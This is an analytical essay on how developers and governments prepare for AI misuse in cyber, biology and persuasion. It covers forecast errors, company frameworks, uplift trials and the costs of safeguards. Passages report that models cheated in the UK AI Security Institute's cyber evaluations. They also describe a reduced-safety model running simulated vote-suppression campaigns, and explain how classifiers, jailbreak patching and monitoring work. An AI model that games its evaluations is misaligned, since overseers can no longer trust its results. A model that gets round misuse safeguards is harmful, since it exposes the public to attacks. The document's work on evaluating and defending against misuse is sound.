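# Preparing for AI misuse when forecasts are wrong: the costs of too much and too little, in cyber, biology and persuasion

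## The decision and the two ways it can go wrong

AI misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks, making a biological weapon or running a large campaign of political deception. Developers and governments guard against it with misuse safeguards, which are any measures that make it harder to do such harm with an AI system or that limit the harm. Safeguards cost money, and many get in the way of legitimate work. They also take time to build, so whoever pays for them usually has to commit before knowing how dangerous the next generation of models will be.

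Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that traditional high-risk industries built up their safety practices by learning from accidents. They doubt that AI companies can rely on the same method, because some of the possible harms are irreversible or global and because capabilities can jump before adequate safeguards exist. The decision about how much to prepare therefore rests on a forecast. Forecasts of AI capability have a poor record, so a sensible planner allows for error in both directions. Over-preparation means having more, earlier or stricter safeguards than the threat turns out to need, and under-preparation means having fewer, later or weaker ones.

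### Who decides, and what they can buy

Developers control the model, so they can restrict what it does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model the company released to the general public in September, describes one such restriction on hacking. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity, and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a classifier. The classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks or reroutes those it flags as risky. On most interfaces, flagged requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. This rerouting is called a fallback. A false positive occurs when the classifier stops a harmless request, such as a student's question about securing a home network.

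False positives are hard to avoid because so much of the knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* notes that the biological capabilities that lead to cures can also lower the barriers to weapons, and that the cyber capabilities that protect vulnerable systems can also create new risks. One way around the problem is trusted access, in which a developer verifies certain users, such as security or biology professionals, and gives them a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic, for example, sells the same underlying model under two names. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the general public gets Fable, which has strong cyber and biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

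Developers also monitor the use of their models. Anthropic (2026) describes four layers of protection: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower classifiers that examine conversations in more detail, and a procedure for finding and patching jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards). The later layers matter because developers don't expect the earlier ones to catch everything.

Governments can require developers to act, and they can pay for public defences themselves. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. Governments sometimes also take part in releasing a model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic worked with the US government to deploy Claude Mythos 5 to a small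 group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

Other people protect the potential targets of an attack. Software maintainers patch flaws, public health bodies watch for outbreaks and stock vaccines, and social media companies remove networks of fake accounts. These are resilience measures, which strengthen the target rather than restrict the AI model. They work just as well against an attacker who uses another company's model or no model at all.

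### One misuse in each domain

In cyber, a criminal gang uses a model to find an unknown flaw in software that many hospitals run, turns the flaw into a working attack and demands a ransom. In biology, someone with an undergraduate science degree gets enough help from a model to produce and release a known dangerous pathogen. In persuasion, a political operative uses a model to run hundreds of false personas for several weeks, aiming to discourage one candidate's supporters from voting.

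The important measure in each case is uplift, the extra ability a person gains from the AI system compared with the other tools available. If the would-be poisoner could have got just as far with a search engine and a textbook, the uplift is zero, however alarming the model's answer looks. From here on, "the threat arrives" means that models give enough uplift, to enough people who want to use it, for serious harm to become a real prospect.

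### The four outcomes

In a simplified version of the decision, the threat either arrives or does not, and the safeguard is either ready or not. The choice then depends on the probability *p* that the threat arrives, the cost *C* of the safeguard, the loss *L* if the threat arrives and the safeguard is not ready, and the share *e* of that loss that the safeguard would prevent.

| | Safeguard ready | Safeguard not ready |
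|---|---|---|
| **Threat arrives** | Harm reduced: pay *C*, still lose (1 − *e*)*L* | Under-preparation: lose *L* |
| **Threat does not arrive** | Over-preparation: pay *C* for nothing | Justified restraint: pay nothing |

An invented example shows how unequal the two mistakes can be. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 and prevents 60% of a loss that would otherwise be 200. If the threat arrives, a decision-maker who prepared loses 90 (10 for the safeguard plus the remaining loss of 80), and one who didn't loses 200. Regret is how much worse a choice turned out than the best choice available in the situation that occurred, so the unprepared decision-maker's regret is 110. If the threat doesn't arrive, the prepared decision-maker's regret is only 10. The imbalance shrinks, and can reverse, if the attack would do less damage or the safeguard costs more.

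A decision-maker may not be able to tell, even afterwards, which row of the table applied. Suppose a company installs a strict biology classifier and no attack follows. The classifier may have deterred someone, or nobody may have been planning an attack. The first case is a success in the top row and the second is a waste in the bottom row, but they can look the same from outside. The people who paid for the safeguard and the people it inconvenienced will tend to interpret the absence of an attack differently.

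Real safeguards can also be wrong to different degrees. Over-preparation can mean that a safeguard is unneeded, too early or too strict. An unneeded safeguard guards against a threat that never comes. One that is too early guards against a real threat but uses up money long before the threat matters. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains an example of a trigger set too early, though it concerned a model's autonomy and not misuse. The company had originally planned to impose stronger safeguards once a model could replicate and adapt on its own. In October 2024 it downgraded that trigger to a checkpoint for further testing, having decided that the ability, at the level first considered, did not call for the stronger standard. Acting early also gives up option value, which is the value of being able to decide later with better information. It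 can also bring lock-in, where a choice is hard to undo because money, rules or institutions have come to depend on it.

A safeguard that is too strict is in place on time but blocks too much. Anthropic acknowledges that it chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers, knowing they would keep blocking some benign work.

Under-preparation can likewise mean a safeguard that is missing, too late or too weak. A country may have no way to spot an unusual outbreak, or maintainers may ship a patch a week after the attacks begin. As a measured example of a weak safeguard, Anthropic reports in the same system card that the safeguards on a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, failed to catch all of a test set of harmful requests to find flaws in compiled software.

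The two mistakes can occur together. A classifier that blocks a hospital's own security team but fails to stop a skilled jailbreaker is both too strict and too weak. Loosening it would let more attackers through and tightening it would block more defenders, so it needs to distinguish between them more accurately.

### How developers treat the three domains

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after the AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Most of the frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer has said stronger safeguards are required. Three leading developers, whose thresholds are paraphrased here, treat cyber, biology and persuasion unevenly.

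| | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | OpenAI (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology** | Two thresholds: significant help for people with basic technical training in making and deploying weapons of catastrophic potential; replacing the rare experts whom a novel weapon would need | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale | High: meaningful help for novices in creating known threats. Critical: enabling experts to develop highly dangerous new ones |
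| **Cyber** | None | Uplift with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm at severe scale | High: removing bottlenecks to large-scale operations by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: doing so without human help against many hardened critical systems, or devising new attack strategies from a general goal |
| **Persuasion** | None | A threshold for harmful manipulation | None |

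These commitments are less firm than they look in a table. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate, and singled out words such as "severe" that come with no measurable condition.

The three agree most about biology. Anthropic promises that, whatever its competitors do, it will keep at least its present protections there, including classifiers, access controls for trusted users, and rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks. The agreement seems to come from the size of the worst case rather than from better estimates. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to translate company thresholds into expected harm, the sum of possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. They got a usable illustration for cyber, with many assumed values, but judged the evidence for biology too thin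 to support any figure.

In cyber, Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much harm a model would add compared with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues observe that the same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching DeepMind's threshold. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 revision, OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to capabilities at its upper level, Critical. Sixteen months later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then awaiting release. Failing to rule out a capability is weaker evidence than finding it, but such a warning leaves little time to design a response.

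Until early 2026, Anthropic's policy described sophisticated cyberattacks as a possible serious risk for which neither the threshold nor the safeguards were yet clear. Anthropic dropped the subject in version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, and has not restored it in version 3.4, effective since 8 July. Its general reason for a narrow policy is that it wants to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and deal with other legal duties in separate documents. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, found no explanation for the removal of cyber. They suggest that the company may have come to think cyber operations unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and they add that cyber had only ever been under "active assessment". Their suggestion is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for regulation, which named large-scale discovery of cyber vulnerabilities as one of four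 catastrophic risks, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

Anthropic nonetheless restricts cyber use heavily, mostly through measures outside its safety policy. Its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, written to meet laws in California and the European Union, has two cyber tiers that help determine which safeguards a model needs before broad release. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known attack techniques but still needs human input for large operations. A Tier 2 model runs complete operations by itself and develops new offensive methods. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but still added blocks because the model was getting closer to Tier 2. Earlier in the year it had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, and *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* quotes its statement that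 the decision did not stem from the requirements of its safety policy.

AI companies have treated persuasion less consistently than cyber or biology. OpenAI's first framework, from late 2023, tracked it alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, but the April 2025 revision removed it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presented the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists the five conditions a danger must meet under the revision: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added its manipulation threshold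 a few months later, reasoning that a model able to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings could cause harm on a severe scale.

Legal duties have since led both of the other companies to cover the subject again. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers harmful manipulation alongside cyber, weapons and loss of control, although OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic's compliance framework has two tiers for manipulation. A model reaches the upper tier if it can run a deceptive influence operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, build trust with its targets, and change their beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

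Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced harmlessness training against that tier. It gave the model simulated social media platforms with account bans and rate limits, and told it to run campaigns lasting several weeks. The model's median scores were 29.5 out of 32 for suppressing votes and 28.5 for inflaming social divisions, both within the range that Anthropic associates with the upper tier. Anthropic still classed the result as inconclusive because the scores were near the test's maximum and the audience consisted of other copies of Claude, which may not react as people would. A developer can therefore test an existing model's persuasive ability thoroughly and remain unsure which row of the table applies.

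## Checking how wrong forecasts have been in each domain

A forecast about AI misuse can be about a test score, uplift to real people or harm in the world. A test score might be the share of hacking exercises that a model solves. Researchers measure uplift by comparing volunteers who attempt a task with the model to volunteers who attempt it without. Harm could be hospitals losing access to their records, a disease outbreak or a changed election result. The probability *p* in the four-outcome table depends on uplift and harm, but much of the record consists of forecasts about test scores, because scores are cheaper to collect and quicker to check.

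Forecasters have missed in both directions, and the direction depends a good deal on which of these they were predicting.

| | Test scores and company ratings | Uplift to people | Harm in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyber** | Rose faster than forecast | Defenders found many more flaws, but also spent much more on looking | No catastrophe in the weeks after a strong model's public release |
| **Biology** | OpenAI's risk rating rose, which forecasters had thought unlikely | Lower than forecast in the laboratory, large on digital tasks | Forecasts for 2028, still open |
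| **Persuasion** | OpenAI dropped the rating before the forecast could resolve | Conversations shift opinions by several points in experiments | Less visible in 2024 than the warnings suggested |

### Cyber: a trend that kept getting faster

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures progress in hacking by the length of task a model can finish alone. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026) explains the method. Models attempt a set of self-contained exercises in which they must find and exploit a weakness in a system. AISI assigns each exercise the time a human expert would need, using real timings for over a third of the exercises and experts' estimates for the rest. From a model's successes and failures, it works out the model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the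 time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI then fits a curve to the horizons of the best models at each date to find the doubling time, which is how long the horizon takes to double.

In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, beat both trends. AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster pace.

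The difference matters because it compounds. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months, and *n* doublings take *n* × *d* months. Four doublings, which would stretch a 16-minute horizon to a little over four hours, take 32 months at the first rate and about 19 at the second. A planner counting from November 2025 would expect a model with a four-hour horizon in July 2028 at the first rate or June 2027 at the second. If a safeguard took two years to build (an invented figure) and work started that month, it would be ready eight months before the later date but five months after the earlier one.

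AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which published the eight-month figure in December 2025, called it an estimated upper bound, so a faster pace did not strictly contradict it. AISI never offered these numbers as predictions, but planners have to extrapolate from something, and anyone who took eight months as the central estimate would have prepared too slowly.

*Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes another estimate, from June 2025, which combined five sets of hacking tests and found a doubling time of roughly five months. AISI's slower estimate came in November. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* summarises a study by the research firm Lyptus, which worked with ten professional security experts and got two estimates, depending on the year in which the curve began.

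| Estimate | Doubling time | Time for four doublings | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, from 2019 (The Decoder) | 9.8 months | 39 months | 5 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 32 months | 8 times |
| Lyptus, from 2024 (The Decoder) | 5.7 months | 23 months | 19 times |
| Peters, June 2025 | about 5 months | 20 months | 28 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 19 months | 34 times |

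The starting date probably explains much of the spread. AISI's 4.7-month figure uses data starting with the reasoning models of late 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering, whereas the data behind its eight-month figure go back to early 2023. When progress is speeding up, including older data makes the current pace look slower than it is. But a shorter period includes only a few models, so AISI recalculated the 4.7-month figure leaving out one model at a time. The results ranged only from 4.1 to 5.0 months.

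The method also has weaknesses that can make scores too low or too high. To keep results comparable over time, AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a chunk of text, often part of a word), which understates what a model could do with more. Only six of the exercises would take an expert eight hours or longer, and AISI has few records of how long people take on those. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the exercises can no longer show where a model of that strength begins to fail. Scores can also be too high, since AISI reported in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. The exercises also cover only some of the skills that a real attack requires.

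The most useful newer estimate comes from AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which repeated the calculation with a limit of 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the higher limit, which shortens the doubling time by three-eighths. AISI didn't give the new doubling time in months, and it can't be found by dividing the earlier 4.7 months by 1.6, because the two trends cover different periods. The higher limit also raised the time horizon of the best models from roughly two hours to 14. A well-funded attacker can buy the extra tokens, so a planner who looked only at results under the lower limit would have underestimated both how capable the models were and how fast they were improving.

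AISI has also misjudged the difficulty of its own tests. Besides the short exercises, it builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must break into through a long chain of steps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

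Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the computing cost of the fastest run at about $50. It also notes that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The result is therefore good evidence that the capability exists, but much weaker evidence that a criminal with the public version could break into a defended company.

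Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar jump on a test of complete attacks, from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On a separate set of challenges involving real software and hardware, success on the hard tier rose from 17% to 39%, but neither model solved any challenge in the top tier. The top tier therefore leaves some room to measure further progress, which AISI's short exercises no longer do.

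Inferring harm from test scores is less certain. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview arrived about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Sceptics replied that no cyber catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's general release. Their point is fair, but it covered only the period up to June 2026, and a successful attack may go unnoticed for months.

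Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, also counted the serious software flaws recorded by 21 large organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise may reflect strong uplift, at least for defenders, but it may also reflect more spending on searches. Anthropic had just committed up to $100 million in credits for companies to search their own code with Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Mythos Preview reported one minor flaw and four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned.

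Forecasts of AI's cyber capability were clearly wrong, but it is not yet clear whether forecasts of harm were. Official opinion has moved with the evidence on capability. In December 2026, the UK's cyber agency published an article titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

Forecasts can come from surveys as well as trend lines. Around the start of 2025 the AI Digest, an online publication, invited its readers to predict where AI would stand at the end of the year, and 421 did. Epoch AI later helped to analyse the answers. Nearly three-quarters of respondents reported some experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. If anything, one would expect such a group to overestimate progress.

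Forecasters underestimated AI progress in cyber. They were asked about Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, on which the best score at the time of the forecast was 35%. The median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. The same people did much better on a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% forecast, 40.7% result) and were slightly too optimistic about fixing real software bugs (88% forecast, 80.9% result). Epoch AI suggests two causes for the cyber miss, based on the reasons a few dozen respondents gave. Some respondents relied on how hard the tasks sounded instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

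The AI Digest also asked about the risk levels in OpenAI's first safety framework, which ran from low through medium and high to critical.

| Question about OpenAI's rating | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity: from low to medium? | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: from medium to high? | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion: from medium to high? | 40% | Unresolved, because OpenAI removed the category |
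| Model autonomy: from low to medium? | 65% | Yes |

Three in ten events forecast at 30% should happen, so one of them happening doesn't prove the forecast wrong. The Brier score grades a forecast by the squared gap between the probability and the outcome. Zero is perfect, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The forecast on the biological question scores (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. The three questions that resolved average 0.26, about the same as always answering 50%. Three questions are far too few to judge the group's skill, but they give a planner little reason to rely heavily on its probabilities.

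The biological question also shows that judging a forecast depends on what counts as the outcome. Under OpenAI's old definition, a model could reach "high" by helping anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to create a threat. Epoch AI concluded that forecasters had underestimated uplift to non-experts. But the question resolved on OpenAI's own rating of its models, and a company can raise a rating as a precaution before anyone has measured uplift directly. Other researchers measured it in the summer of 2025, and forecasters turned out to have overestimated it.

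### Biology: large gains on screen, small ones at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners in a laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked through tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing harmless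 viral particles. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The models may still have helped a little. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also progressed further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

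The participants' experience suggests why the effect was small. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and beginners could not easily spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because the skills are easier to copy from a video than from a written explanation. Over the eight weeks, participants using language models lost some confidence in them, while those without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

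For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome beforehand: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
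| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Everyone expected too many beginners to succeed, with or without AI. The virologists were furthest off, perhaps because experts forget how hard the basics are. The forecasters may not all have overestimated the uplift, however. So few people finished that the ratio of the two groups' success rates could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62, and every forecast ratio in the table falls inside that range. The virologists' ratio is close to the pooled estimate of 1.4, although dividing one median by another is only a rough guide to what they believed. The researchers calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Its results make a very large effect in mid-2025 unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

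Language models have helped novices more on digital tasks. Scale Labs and its partners gave novices computer-based problems, such as troubleshooting virology experiments and designing plasmids, which are small rings of DNA. Novices with language models beat those with internet search on nearly all of the problems, and beat trained experts on several. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, gives the overall gain in accuracy as 4.16 times and reports it alongside the Active Site result. AISI found that novices with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, though a beginner can apparently produce a good plan and still fail to carry it out.

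There is some evidence on the other side. AISI mentions internal studies in which novices with a language model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Without a comparison group's success rate, these results show that novices can do such tasks with AI but give little indication of how much it helped. Hong and colleagues, however, found that heavier users did no better than light users at growing cells.

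All of this evidence goes out of date quickly. The Active Site participants used models from the summer of 2025, and the researchers caution against treating their result as a worst case. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a more recent trial, in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus using either the developer's new model, Beam, or a rival, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material uplift, but the sample was small, one participant's result was an outlier, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The company says its laboratory trials are at an early stage. The best public evidence on beginners doing physical work is therefore more than a year older than the models now on sale.

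Forecasts of harm are much less precise than forecasts of laboratory skill. Parry and colleagues asked the same 77 people for the probability that, in 2028, a human-caused outbreak would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Laboratory accidents counted as well as attacks. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more.

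Those two quartiles differ by a factor of 200. If such an outbreak killed 100,000 people, the expected harm would be five deaths at the lower figure and 1,000 at the higher one. A planner could therefore justify very different budgets while staying within the middle half of expert opinion. No outcome before 2028 will show which figure is more accurate, and even then a year without an outbreak would be about equally likely under either.

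The trial moved these estimates only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing its results, 26 lowered their figure, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The forecasters seem to regard laboratory skill as one obstacle among several. When they were asked to imagine a repeat trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded and 5% of people without it did, their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift roughly doubled it. They expected a much lower success rate in the near term, with median forecasts for the group with AI of 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one.

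These later forecasts may turn out too low, as many forecasts of test scores have. Experts can also be unaware of what models can do now. In a 2025 survey on biological risk, they did not know that models had already reached one of the capabilities the survey asked about.

### Persuasion: the 2024 warnings and the 2025 experiments

More than two billion people lived in countries that held national elections in 2024, and many observers expected AI to do visible damage. Nearly 1,500 experts surveyed for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the following two years. The typical worry was that a deepfake (a realistic fake recording or image) would appear too late for anyone to correct it.

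Retrospective studies found less than that. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) reviewed a database of political uses of AI around the world and saw no intent to deceive in half of the cases. A campaign might, for example, have used AI to translate a candidate's speech. They judged that someone could have made content similar to the deceptive half cheaply without AI, so the uplift was small. Meta reported at the end of the year that AI-generated material made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around the major elections.

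Both counts include only material that somebody noticed, and neither measures whether it changed anyone's vote. Still, they suggest that people who expected an obvious flood of effective fakes in 2024 overestimated the harm.

It would be risky to apply that lesson to chatbots that argue with people one at a time. In December 2025 AISI announced a study in *Science* by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which almost 77,000 people in the UK discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. In the most persuasive setup, a conversation moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed. More than a third of the effect remained a month later.

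In the study, training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasive effect by up to 51%, and choosing better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Using a larger model or tailoring the message to the individual made less difference. If these results hold, forecasts of persuasive ability based only on model size will miss much of what matters, because an operator could make an existing model considerably more persuasive without waiting for the next one. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

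Views about policy issues are easier to shift than a choice between candidates in a heated race. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) reports experiments around three elections. Before the 2024 US presidential vote, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Both effects were small, but the larger was roughly four times what earlier research had found for video advertisements. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around ten points.

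The experiments measure uplift under favourable conditions, since the researchers recruited people who agreed to have the conversation, whereas a political operative has to find an audience first. As an invented example, suppose a conversation moves a voter by four points and 2% of the electorate have one. The average shift across the electorate is then 0.08 points, which would matter only in an extremely close race. If 30% have one, perhaps because a popular assistant has a built-in slant, the average shift is 1.2 points.

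A useful forecast of harm from persuasion would therefore have to predict reach as well as persuasive skill. OpenAI removed its persuasion rating, which had been a public measure of that skill, and Anthropic's simulated campaigns could not show how many voters a real campaign would reach.

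## Counting the cost of safeguards that come too early or are too strict

In the four-outcome table, *C* stands for everything a safeguard costs, including losses that never appear in the developer's accounts, such as the work a virologist would have done with an answer she didn't get. These losses are much harder to measure than spending on classifiers, which a company can look up.

| Cost | Who bears it | How to measure it |
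|---|---|---|
| Money and computing | Developers, then their customers | Extra computing per request; staff time |
| Blocked legitimate work | Users | Share of harmless requests flagged in each profession, multiplied by the value lost each time |
| Delayed benefits | Patients and the wider public | Length of the delay, multiplied by the value of having the result sooner |
| Weaker tools for defenders | Security teams and the people they protect | Time taken to find and fix a flaw, with and without the stronger model |
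| Users moving to less guarded models | Developers, and possibly the public | Users' traffic before and after a safeguard changes |
| Lost trust | Developers and governments | Cancelled contracts, surveys, willingness to share information |

The six rows overlap, so adding them up would count some losses twice. For example, a hospital security team that gets a refusal loses legitimate work, has a weaker tool and may switch to another model.

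### Money and computing

Extra computing is the easiest burden to measure, and for classifiers it has fallen quickly. An early version of Anthropic's weapons classifiers used separate classifiers for requests and answers. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI hardware that also surveys how leading companies screen their traffic, this version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

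*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the computation the system needs by adopting the two-stage screening that Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards also use. Only suspicious conversations, about a tenth of the total in one version, reach the slower and more accurate classifier. The first stage can raise many false alarms because the conversations it flags are only checked again. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, which needs almost no extra computation because it reuses calculations the main model has already made.

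An intermediate version of the system needed about 50% more computing than the original, and the final version needed about a fortieth as much as the intermediate one. Given the original's overhead of 23.7%, the final version's overhead would be roughly 23.7% × 1.5 ÷ 40, or 0.9%. That fits the estimate of about 1% that *Exstill* attributes to Anthropic. The final version flagged only 0.05% of live traffic.

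Screening may become more expensive again as models spend more time acting and less time chatting. OpenAI monitors everything its Astra model does with tools when customers use it, and says this takes significant computing. That monitoring is meant to catch misbehaviour by the model, but detecting misuse by customers would require processing the same long records.

Skilled staff are also scarce. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), in the month before it launched Claude Fable 5, the company moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards. By doing so, it gave up whatever those people would otherwise have built.

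### Why rare misuse produces so many false positives

Suppose a developer receives 10 million biology requests, of which 1 in 100,000 is malicious. Its classifier blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore blocks 95 of the 100 malicious requests and about 100,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones. The classifier handles about 99% of all requests correctly, but fewer than one in a thousand of the requests it blocks is malicious.

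In general, let *m* be the malicious share of requests, *s* the share of malicious requests that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. For each harmful request it stops, the classifier then stops *f*(1 − *m*) ÷ (*s* × *m*) harmless ones. When *m* is tiny, that number is large even for a good classifier. The same invented classifier performs very differently as misuse becomes rarer:

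| Malicious share of requests | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Harmless stops per harmful stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95,000 | 99,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,500 | 99,900 | 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 950 | 99,990 | 105 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95 | 99,999 | 1,053 |

Catching more attackers barely changes the ratio of harmless to malicious requests blocked. With one malicious request in 100,000, a classifier that caught all of them would stop only five more and would still block about 100,000 harmless ones. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% would have a much bigger effect, reducing the number of harmless requests blocked to about 5,000. Cunningham and colleagues achieved a flag rate of 0.05%, but they measured it across all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with biology. A developer would struggle to reach that rate on biology questions alone, where harmless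 and harmful requests look more alike.

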